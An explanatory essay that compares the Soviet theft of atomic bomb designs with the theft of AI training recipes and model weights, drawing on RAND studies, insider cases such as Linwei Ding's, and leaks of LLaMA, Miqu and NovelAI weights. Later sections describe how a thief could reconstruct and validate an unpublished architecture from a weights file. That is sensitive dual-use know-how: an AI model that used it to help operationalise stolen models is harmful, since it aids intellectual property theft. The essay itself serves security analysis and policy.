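# Stolen blueprints and stolen AI model weights: where the comparison holds and where it fails

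## What thieves can take from an AI developer, and the argument at issue

The theft of AI technology is the unauthorised copying of what a company needs to build or run an advanced AI system. Writers often compare it with older espionage, especially the Soviet theft of American atomic secrets in the 1940s, when a state obtained detailed designs and then spent years turning them into a weapon. Much of what an AI company owns resembles those designs, but the file that contains a finished model may be different, because a thief who copies it can in principle start using the model straight away. The older cases may therefore be a good guide to the theft of designs but a misleading one to the theft of finished models, and this difference affects what companies and governments should guard most closely.

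### What a developer holds

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes its answers using a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Training is the costly process that produces them. The developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file and determine how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model to get answers.

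Training an AI model costs far more than running it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the computing cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Both models are now several generations old, but the gap explains why a thief would want the weights. A thief who copies them gets the result of the training and pays only to run the model. RAND also estimated that the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, take up terabytes, which gives a defender some chance of noticing a copy as it is being transferred out.

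Thieves can also take the know-how that produced the weights. An algorithmic insight is a single technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper. A training recipe is the whole set of insights, settings and data choices that a developer needs to train a given model. As *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, the same recipe can exist as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads, so a thief can go after it by breaking into a computer, taking documents or drawing an employee into conversation.

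Some parts of the recipe are worth stealing separately. One is the architecture, the structure that engineers give a model before training begins. RAND notes that it is compact enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building. A thief who already has the weights might also be able to infer the architecture from them. Another part is the source code for training and serving the model, which can be tens of thousands of lines long. A third is the training data. Developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they have less control over it than over the weights, and a rival may be able to assemble something similar without stealing anything.

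Some developers, including Google, also design their own AI chips. A chip design is a blueprint in the ordinary sense, a description of how to make something. A thief who steals one still needs a factory that can make the chip, and very few companies run one.

A model's answers are also an asset, and the developer gives them out every day. A rival can train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that three American security agencies had accused China-based companies of doing this.

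The last category is the people who know the work. Some of what they know is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea, thought tacit knowledge was especially important in choosing which problems to work on. AI researchers talk in a similar way about "taste", the ability to sense which experiment will be worth the effort. A spy cannot copy taste from documents, but a competitor can hire someone who has it or spend months learning beside that person.

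These assets overlap. Weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, and a new employee may already know half a recipe. But the assets differ greatly in which complementary resources a thief must add to use them. For AI, these are mostly chips, staff, software and data. An asset is directly executable if it works for the thief with only widely available complementary resources. A thief who steals knowledge also needs absorptive capacity, which is the ability to understand and use knowledge from outside. For example, a country with no physicists could not do much with the plans of a reactor.

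### A stolen design: the atomic bomb

Between 1939 and 1941, the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a nuclear chain reaction. They also calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right material, in a paper that went unpublished because of the German invasion. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian David Holloway concludes from this that Soviet scientists could use what the spies sent, and could have gone ahead without it, though more slowly.

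Soviet spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material out of the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The most valuable item was the design of the implosion bomb, the type that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium until a chain reaction runs through it. Soviet intelligence received that design from two separate spies. The second copy was useful because Soviet officials worried constantly about planted falsehoods. A British report on the feasibility of a bomb had reached Moscow as early as October 1941 but had gone unused. The German army was closing on the city at the time, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, apparently suspected disinformation.

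A design for a plutonium bomb is useless without plutonium, which a state has to manufacture. It must mine and refine uranium, run it in a reactor, and chemically separate the small amount of plutonium that forms. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get the uranium. Early that year the whole project employed roughly a thousand people. By 1951, according to official figures, it employed more than 600,000. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. About 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works, where the stolen papers were most directly useful.

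Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, first promised a bomb for 1947. The project's first industrial reactor did not start up until June 1948, and trouble with plutonium production then forced his engineers to shut it down. The parallel effort to enrich uranium produced no weapons-grade material until 1951. The engineers had their first plutonium metal in mid-1949, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that copied the American design. The speed astonished American officials, even though the test came two years later than Kurchatov had first promised.

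Physical material mattered a great deal to the Soviet bomb project. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada who spied for the Soviets, gave them 162 micrograms of uranium-235, but a bomb takes kilograms. At the end of the war, a Soviet search party found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. According to Khariton, Kurchatov estimated that this one find saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

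The 10,000 pages may have saved the Soviet Union two or three years. Holloway's best estimate, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, is that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, cites estimates of about two years without naming their source. One account in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies* puts more weight on savings in money and labour, saying that the Soviets could skip approaches that had failed for the Americans and so built the bomb at a fraction of the cost. The CIA recounts that in October 1946, before American analysts knew how much the spies had taken, they judged that a Soviet bomb would probably come between 1950 and 1953. That range fits Holloway's date for a programme without espionage, but the analysts had very little evidence,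 so the fit may be luck.

These figures are judgments about what would have happened without the spying, not measurements. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, given how laboriously Soviet scientists checked and adapted what they received, though he grants that it spared them much uncertainty. There is little disagreement that espionage probably brought the bomb forward and that the Soviet Union would have built one anyway. Even a gain of two years can matter. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to it in 1950, and on one reading he did so partly because by then he had a bomb to deter the Americans.

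### The argument in five premises

If the Soviet case is a guide to AI, a state that steals AI secrets will gain something, but slowly and only after building a great deal itself. According to the argument below, this is true of some AI assets but not of model weights.

1. What a thief gains from a stolen asset depends on what must be added to make it work.
2. Blueprints and training recipes need much added.
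3. Model weights need little added.
4. So past experience of slow, partial gains is a poor guide to the theft of weights and a good guide to the theft of recipes.
5. So weights should be protected first.

Much of the material comes from researchers at RAND. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a frontier model's weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. An earlier RAND study lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights: the architecture and computing power for inference.

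Few people would reject premise 1 outright, but it is incomplete. The gain also depends on what the thief would have achieved without the theft, which in the Soviet case was nearly everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a thief who cannot carry out a stolen recipe may sell it to someone who can. In that case, the gain depends on the buyer's resources rather than the thief's.

Premise 2, that blueprints and recipes need much added, is clearly true of bombs. For AI, how much must be added depends on the technique and the thief. Some insights fit into a few sentences, and a small team can apply some of them cheaply to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. A large rival developer already has chips, data and engineers, and may lack only the technique.

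The argument depends most on premise 3, that weights need little added, and the dispute over it is mostly about facts. RAND gives the price of inference per thousand tokens, but how much hardware a thief needs depends on the scale of use. Putting one question to a model takes very little, while running thousands of copies day and night takes a lot. The file also may not run outside the systems its developer built for it. Even a model that runs perfectly only gives answers, so a thief who wants a weapon or a working cyberattack still needs the skill to act on them, unless the model can supply that too.

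Both halves of premise 4 can be challenged. The claim that history is a poor guide to the theft of weights assumes that past thefts were all of designs. But spies and thieves have also taken finished things that worked at once, and those thefts may be the better precedent. The claim that history is a good guide to the theft of recipes assumes that a training recipe is enough like a bomb design. Following a recipe requires chips rather than uranium mines, and a company may already own chips or be able to rent them. Building the model could therefore take much less time than the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test.

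Premise 5 is the one that matters for policy, but it does not follow from the other four alone. An asset that a thief can use quickly is not necessarily the most valuable one to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain insights are in some respects "more strategically valuable than any single model", because a developer can apply them to successive generations of models, while a stolen file stays as it was when it was taken. RAND's second reason for starting with weights was that they are easier to defend. The file is large and most work with it does not require full read access, whereas many researchers and engineers have to know the architecture. A developer might therefore protect its weights first because that effort is more likely to succeed, even if it thought its recipes were worth more.

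A developer can protect both its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their security levels for insights on top of the earlier levels for weights, partly because a thief who gets the weights may learn some of the recipe from them. They leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection.

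## Training recipes as stolen know-how

Premise 2 holds that a thief must add a great deal to a blueprint or a training recipe before it yields anything. Scholars of firms and weapons programmes reached similar conclusions long before AI companies had valuable secrets. Their work supports the premise for most thieves, but it also suggests that the premise matters much less for one kind of thief.

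### Why stolen designs disappoint

Some firms make good use of outside knowledge while others with the same access do not. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) attributed this to differences in absorptive capacity. They argued that this capacity begins with recognising the value of outside information and depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Earlier studies had found that companies that did their own research made better use of outside information, and Cohen and Levinthal suggested that research produces both new inventions and the ability to understand other people's. If so, a company that closed its laboratory and relied on information leaked from rivals would soon be unable to understand it.

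The usual criticism is that nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly. Researchers often use research spending as a stand-in for it, and the theory then comes close to a claim that firms that do a lot of research are good at research. The theory also sets no threshold, so a defender can't use it to work out how much a particular thief needs to know. A thief is also worse placed than the firms in the theory, which can license a technique and send their engineers to ask questions about it.

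In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. They wrote in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan Project first expected the fissile material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought the design would pose little difficulty. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers learn mainly from practice and from one another, a world that stopped designing nuclear weapons could lose the ability to make them, even if every document survived.

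An American experiment of the 1960s counts against the claim that a lack of tacit knowledge holds back new weapons programmes. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified material and asked for a credible bomb design. They produced one on paper, which left most of the engineering undone, but their success suggests that capable newcomers can work out a good deal that nobody has taught them. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a would-be nuclear state needs besides trained specialists, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money and a test site. When a programme that lacks several of these runs late, it is also hard to know how much of the delay comes from missing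 tacit knowledge.

In AI research, the obvious example of tacit knowledge is taste in choosing experiments. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has observed that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley have much better taste than beginners, and that professors have better taste still. A stolen recipe contains the results of its developers' taste, because it records which ideas worked, but it doesn't give the thief that taste. A thief who lacks it can follow the recipe but will struggle to write the next one. Nobody has measured how much better the best laboratory's taste is than the second best's. The smaller the difference, the more the second laboratory could build on a stolen recipe.

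*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that weapons have become harder to copy because modern ones contain far more components, each of which has to work with all the others. Many writers had assumed that globalisation and hacking would make copying easier. The paper compares Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's new battleships before the First World War, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 fighter even though its hackers had stolen data on American aircraft. Gilli and Gilli argue that the know-how for such an aircraft is spread through large organisations and that no set of files contains all of it.

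Two cases a century apart are weak evidence of a general trend, and China can gain from what its hackers took without matching the F-22. The argument also applies to some parts of AI development better than others. Much of the difficulty of building a fighter lies in metals and machining that drawings describe poorly, whereas a copy of a computer program is identical to the original. AI development most resembles building a fighter in the data centre, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

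### What a recipe consists of

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their RAND study of algorithmic insights in July 2026, after consulting twenty experts on AI and security. Their definition of an insight excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public. They sort insights into three classes by the stage at which a developer uses them.

- Pretraining and training-time insights improve the model before and during its main training. Examples are the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and better ways to clean data at scale.
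- Post-training insights improve a model after that, usually at low cost. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train the model towards answers that people prefer.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it. Quantization, for instance, stores the weights at lower precision so that they take up less memory.

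Premise 2 fits these classes to different degrees. A new architecture is worth little to a thief who cannot afford to train a large model. A post-training technique requires an existing model, which the thief can download for free. An inference technique may only require changing how someone runs or prompts a model they already have.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list six properties in which insights differ. Four affect security. Size is how much information the insight contains, and access is how many people need it for their work. Medium is where it exists, for instance in code, on slides or in someone's memory. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product. The other two affect the insight's value to a thief. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models and hardware, and shelf life is the time before rivals find it for themselves or something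 better replaces it.

They found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The central idea of the transformer is compact enough that, according to participants in their workshop, something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. But none of the six properties measures what a thief must add to use an insight, which can be very expensive even when the insight is very easy to steal.

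Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the lasting value of an insight a "generative advantage", and their example is RLHF. A rival that stole RLHF's core techniques before they were published would have gained no new model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterward more usable.

The history of RLHF suggests what else a thief of a training recipe would have needed. When OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 in 2022, it hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A small company could have hired that many contractors, but the base model was the expensive part, and few organisations then had a good one. Today anyone can download one, so a thief who stole a comparable post-training secret would need to add much less.

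### What a year's lead is worth

The value of a training recipe can be roughly measured by the computing power it saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), based on language models from 2012 to 2023, that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose recipe is *t* months ahead gets as much from each chip as from 2^(*t*/8) chips with the old methods. A twelve-month lead makes each chip equivalent to 2^1.5, or about 2.8, chips.

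Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power to train a model, with methods one year ahead of the thief's. For each case, the table shows how much computing power it would have taken to produce the model the thief ends up with using the thief's old methods.

| Thief's own computing power for training | Old methods | Stolen recipe | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 283 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 283 |
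| 10 | 10 | 28 | 283 |
| 100 | 100 | 283 | 283 |

A stolen recipe makes the thief's own computing power more productive, so a thief with no computing power gains nothing from it. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips would need a recipe about 27 months ahead of its own methods to make up the shortage. Stolen weights give any thief that can run the model the result of the computing power the victim used to train it.

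The comparison is more realistic if the thief is behind in chips as well as methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. A developer one year behind in both is therefore behind by a factor of about 14, with a factor of 2.8 from methods and five from computing power. Stealing the recipe removes only the gap in methods.

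The figure of 2.8 is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so a year's lead could be worth a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. Their estimate also covers all progress in methods, including published work. A thief gains only from methods it did not already know, which for a competent rival may amount to much less than a year's progress.

The benefit of a stolen recipe also depends on how much computing power the thief has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations and found that some of the largest gains, above all from the transformer, grow with the amount of computing power used. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. If they are right, a small thief would gain less than the table's factor of 2.8, while a large rival might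 gain more.

But the calculation leaves out the search for the recipe. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training run of its V3 model, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the company uses its hardware for many things. Still, a final run can be a small part of what a developer spends. As with the Soviet bomb, part of the gain from stealing a finished recipe is that the thief can skip many of the experiments that failed.

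### A sentence, a codebase and a rival laboratory

Insights short enough to explain in a conversation are the easiest to steal, but they vary greatly in the resources needed to use them. Someone could have explained the transformer's main idea over dinner in early 2017, and the listener would still have needed a great many chips to build anything like GPT-3. Chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to work through a problem in steps, is just as easy to explain, and anyone with access to a capable model could try it the same evening. Premise 2 is false for secrets like chain-of-thought prompting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference insights for this reason.

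Sometimes a rival can learn a method without the conversation. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which spends extra computing power on a problem before it answers. OpenAI kept the details of its method secret, but DeepSeek published a competitive model, R1, four months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A laboratory with good researchers can learn a large part of the secret by seeing that an approach works.

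A complete training codebase is harder to compare to a blueprint. A bomb design is only a set of instructions for people to follow, whereas training code carries out much of the work when it runs. The code also contains thousands of small decisions that its developers may never have explained to anyone, so it captures some knowledge that would otherwise stay tacit. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Only three needed significant manual intervention, because software handled the rest. A thief's engineers would face similar interruptions, but the thief could copy that software too.

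Even so, engineers write the code for particular chips, networks and storage systems, and a thief with different equipment has to adapt it. The thief also needs the data, and has to pay for the whole training run before the code produces a model. The codebase is therefore executable, but not directly executable in the sense that matters here, because large training clusters are not widely available.

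The premise is weakest when the thief is a rival laboratory that already has the chips, data and staff, as in the bottom row of the table. Once its engineers had checked and adapted the stolen methods, it could start a training run and might have a model within months. That model would be as good as the victim's, and the laboratory could use the recipe again for the next one, so a stolen recipe could be worth more to it than stolen weights.

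The Soviet Union was only partly such a rival, since it had the physicists but not the mines or the reactors. The largest Chinese AI developers have the researchers and much of the equipment, though they have fewer advanced chips than their American competitors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek, which came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly through better methods. They do not suggest that DeepSeek stole those methods, but its results indicate how much a laboratory of that quality could do with a good recipe from any source.

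### Insiders who took trade secrets

The best-documented theft of AI know-how is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on its systems for training large models. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The copying removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. According to The Wire China, he took more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors alleged that they contained 105 trade secrets. Google discovered the extent of the theft only in late December 2023, after an outsider told the company that Ding had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing.

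A former Google engineer took know-how about infrastructure but no model weights. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the architecture of Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. These are close to traditional blueprints. To use them fully, a thief would have had to manufacture chips, or at least buy thousands from another company and adapt the software.

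Ding had none of this. One Chinese company turned him down because he had too little experience developing graphics processors, the more common type of AI chip. According to The Wire China, a recruiter passed on a concern after another interview that Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google built most of its infrastructure itself and integrated it so tightly. He agreed to become chief technology officer of a Beijing start-up, but its pitch for $5 million to $8 million failed to win over several prominent investors. One wanted a fuller explanation of how the technology would work. He then founded his own company, which had two full-time employees and one part-timer. He told investors that he could copy and improve Google's computing platform, and a start-up incubator took a 7 per cent stake.

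In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* noted. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the United States nevertheless imposed sanctions on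 five Chinese entities with ties to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

No one has shown that anyone built anything from the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding passed them on, or that he opened them after uploading them to his own account. An expert witness for the defence found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. According to a defence memorandum summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), the judge found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. If Ding did profit, it was probably by impressing investors, and his job at Google may have been enough to impress them without the files.

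The case fits premise 2 but is a weak test of it. Ding had almost no chips or staff, and FBI agents searched his house about six weeks after his presentation in Beijing. He never reached the point of trying to put what he had stolen into practice. A company with a large computing cluster and a few hundred engineers might have found useful ideas in the same pages.

Peter Kisang Kim, an engineer at the American networking-chip maker Broadcom, took trade secrets shortly before he left and consulted them while he worked for a Chinese start-up. A court sentenced him to eight months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. Kim was already an experienced engineer in the industry, so he had the background to understand what he had taken.

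Anthony Levandowski's case is closer to that of the well-equipped rival. He took files from Google's self-driving car programme and later became an executive at Uber, which had plenty of money and its own self-driving programme. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and had to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 without having caught up with Google's. This is weak evidence of what the files were worth, because a lawsuit by Google's sister company and a fatal crash had both set Uber's programme back.

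Cases like these are also a biased sample, because a theft reaches court only when somebody notices it. They tend to involve employees acting for themselves, and a company that finds out early may stop them before they can build anything. A state that copied a training recipe from a hacked laptop and gave it to an established laboratory might leave no court record, and the laboratory's next model would look like the product of its own research.

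## Whether a stolen weights file works on arrival

Linwei Ding took thousands of pages of Google's know-how but lacked nearly everything he needed to use them. If premise 3 is right, a thief who takes a model's weights is much better placed, because he needs little besides the file. He does need chips, but even with plenty of them he would still have to turn the file into a working model. How hard that is depends mostly on software, and past leaks of weights provide some direct evidence.

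### A test for direct executability

An asset is directly executable if it works for a thief using only widely available complementary resources. It works if it does for the thief what it does for its owner. Only the quality of the result matters, so a stolen model that gives the same answers at five times the cost still works. A resource is widely available if a stranger can download, buy, rent or hire it without the owner's help. The thief may have to assemble and adapt things, but an asset is not directly executable if the thief must first invent something or build a factory. Whether an asset qualifies can change over time, since software that only one company had last year may be free today.

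A stolen blueprint does not work on arrival, because even a thief who owns the right factory must first build the machine it describes. A captured machine works if fuel, spare parts and trained operators are easy to find. That is true of a lorry almost everywhere, but of a modern fighter aircraft in very few places. Whether stolen source code works depends on the hardware it needs. A payroll program will run on an ordinary computer, whereas frontier training code needs a large cluster.

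A weights file contains only numbers, and a computer can do nothing with them until a program specifies the arithmetic. A stolen file therefore works on arrival only if the thief can easily get that program and a few smaller things.

### What the file contains and what it lacks

Many open-weight models come in a format called safetensors, which *Transposing tensor files* explains. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header lists the name, shape (such as the number of rows and columns) and position of every array of numbers in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves.

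An engineer can learn about the model's structure from the names and shapes. In one small language model, the header lists an array called "model.embed_tokens.weight" with 49,152 rows and 576 columns, which means the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and represents each as 576 numbers. Other names include a layer number, so the engineer can also count the layers.

A thief needs three more components to get an answer out of the model. A tokenizer cuts the user's text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. Code for the architecture combines those numbers with the weights in the right order and produces a score for every possible next token. Serving software loads the weights onto the chips, runs that code, picks a token, turns it back into text and repeats, usually for many users at once.

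| Component | Can a thief infer it from the file? | Does it usually lie beside the file? | Does free software supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, their width, size of the vocabulary | Yes, from names and shapes | Yes, in a short settings file | Not needed |
| Settings that involve no weights | Mostly by trial and error | Yes, in the settings file or the code | For published designs |
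| Code for the architecture | In part | On the developer's servers | For published designs |
| Tokenizer | Only its size | Yes | For some models |
| Serving software | No | On the developer's servers | Yes |

The settings in the second row cause the most trouble. One is the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies to the numbers passing through each layer. The formula contains no weights, so it may leave no trace in the file.

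A thief without the tokenizer would face something like a cipher, with tens of thousands of numbers and no list of the words they stand for. The thief could probably solve it, because the model can produce unlimited text to analyze. In practice, engineers keep the tokenizer, a small file, with the weights, and some formats combine the two. *Model Card for gemma-4-E2B-it (QAT, GGUF)* describes a version of a small Google model in one such format, GGUF, which has the tokenizer built in, "so nothing ships alongside it".

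### Three leaks

On 6 October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an American company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. Its image model was soon circulating online. The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, and a free program for running Stable Diffusion already existed. On 10 October, the Chinese-language guide novelai.dev said the program's newest version would start even on a graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory.

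Getting the same pictures as paying customers took a little more work. NovelAI had changed how the model processed prompts, using the output of the text encoder's second-last layer instead of its last. Users had to choose a matching setting, and *CLiP Skip*, a guide to that setting, warns that changing it carelessly will most likely corrupt the images. By 11 October, novelai.dev listed another setting that brought the pictures closer to the official ones. But the intruders had taken source code as well as weights, so the case doesn't clearly show how useful the weights file would be on its own.

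Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that it leaked on 3 March, when someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quoted a user who had loaded the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory once the download finished. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, another user ran the largest version, with 65 billion weights, on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip.

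A week after the leak, the programmer Simon Willison had LLaMA running on a laptop, and his notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* (2023), list every step. He used llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov had just written. Willison compiled it, converted the weights to its format, and quantized them, which shrank the 7-billion-weight file from 13 gigabytes to 3.9. He didn't need to know how the model worked, because Gerganov had already built that knowledge into the program, and Gerganov could consult the paper and code that Meta had published. The model continued text rather than following instructions, and Willison could not get it to summarise anything, but the copies that Meta gave to researchers had the same limitation.

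The third leak took even less work to use. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed its origin and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, in a statement that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced. The file was a quantized copy of an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. At four bits each, its 70 billion weights take up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on two gaming graphics cards. Users were publishing test results within days, and The Decoder reported that in most of them the leaked model equalled or beat Mistral's best openly released model.

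All three models pass the test easily, but they were small and their designs were public. The largest had 70 billion weights, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion according to NVIDIA. Each leaked model either had a published description or was a variant of something that free software could already run. A 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have neither advantage.

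### An unpublished architecture

Google put a small language model, Gemini Nano, into its Chrome browser in 2024, and users soon found the weights on their own disks. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* gives short instructions for running the file in MediaPipe, Google's free software. A user called QuietImpostor then converted the weights to the standard format and posted them as *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, with the tokenizer and a 216-byte settings file. Other programs could not run this version because, as a participant explained in Johntaber's discussion *QuietImpostor/Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, "the code to run the model doesn't exist yet". When someone in *how to quantize to GGUF quantization* asked what stopped them from writing the code themselves, another user replied that it would be "very very very hard".

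So the weights worked immediately, but only with the developer's software. The people discussing them were hobbyists, who had little reason to keep trying because they could download other small models for free. A state with a stolen frontier model would have plenty of reason to keep trying.

*Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) introduced another Google model, a small one with a new architecture, on 20 May 2025. Google at first distributed it only in compiled form. According to SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n*, a programmer reverse-engineered the file with help from Claude and Gemini, which interpreted the low-level instructions and drafted equivalent code. He identified the main innovations, including a way to halve the memory the model needs, but did not produce a version that ran, even though his compiled file included the sequence of operations, which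 bare weights lack. Five weeks after the preview, Hugging Face, which maintains the most widely used free library of model code, added the architecture, so outsiders no longer had to infer it.

Small details of the design can matter a lot. In Gemma 3n, each layer adds the output of a small side branch to the output of its main attention step and divides the sum by √2, which is not a weight. pccx's *Gemma 3N* warns that if a programmer gets such rules wrong, "the model still runs but the output distribution drifts silently". Newer models have more of these rules. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), each layer in DeepSeek-V4.1 keeps a detailed record of only the latest 128 positions in the text, and most layers also use up to 512 compressed entries for earlier text. A thief might not be able to infer either number from the shapes of the arrays.

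A thief does have a cheap way to check a guess, which is to run the reconstructed model on ordinary text and measure how well it predicts each token:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower L means better prediction. Training adjusted the weights to suit one exact sequence of arithmetic, so the correct reconstruction should normally have a lower L than a nearly correct one. Each trial takes minutes, whereas Soviet physicists could test their copied bomb only by building it. Twenty unknown yes-or-no settings have about a million combinations, but an engineer who can settle them one at a time needs only a few dozen trials. This method works badly when several settings are wrong at once and the output is gibberish whichever one the engineer changes. If the victim sells access to the model, the thief can also compare the reconstruction's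 answers with the original's.

In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one participant put the total effort anywhere from "many person-months" to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the design contained. The same person thought it unrealistic that a thief would have only the weights, because whoever can steal them can probably steal important parts of the code as well. RAND likewise considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights. A server that answers customers' questions needs access to both the weights and the code that uses them, so an intruder who controls that server can copy both. A thief who copies a backup from a storage system might get only the weights, which would make an unknown architecture a much more serious obstacle.

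### Weights arranged for unusual chips

Several developers run their models on chips that few outsiders own, such as Google's TPUs. They may split the arrays among many chips or reorder them to suit the hardware, which can make the weights unreadable elsewhere. For example, after visible-cx converted a Google model for Apple's software in *Gemma 4 E4B*, the new files no longer worked in any of the usual free programs and needed a separate table to load.

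However, a programmer who knows how the numbers were rearranged can restore their original order. QuietImpostor's script for converting Gemini Nano was 11.6 kilobytes, about the length of a short essay. Rounding does lose some precision, but if the owner serves the rounded version, its own copy has the same loss.

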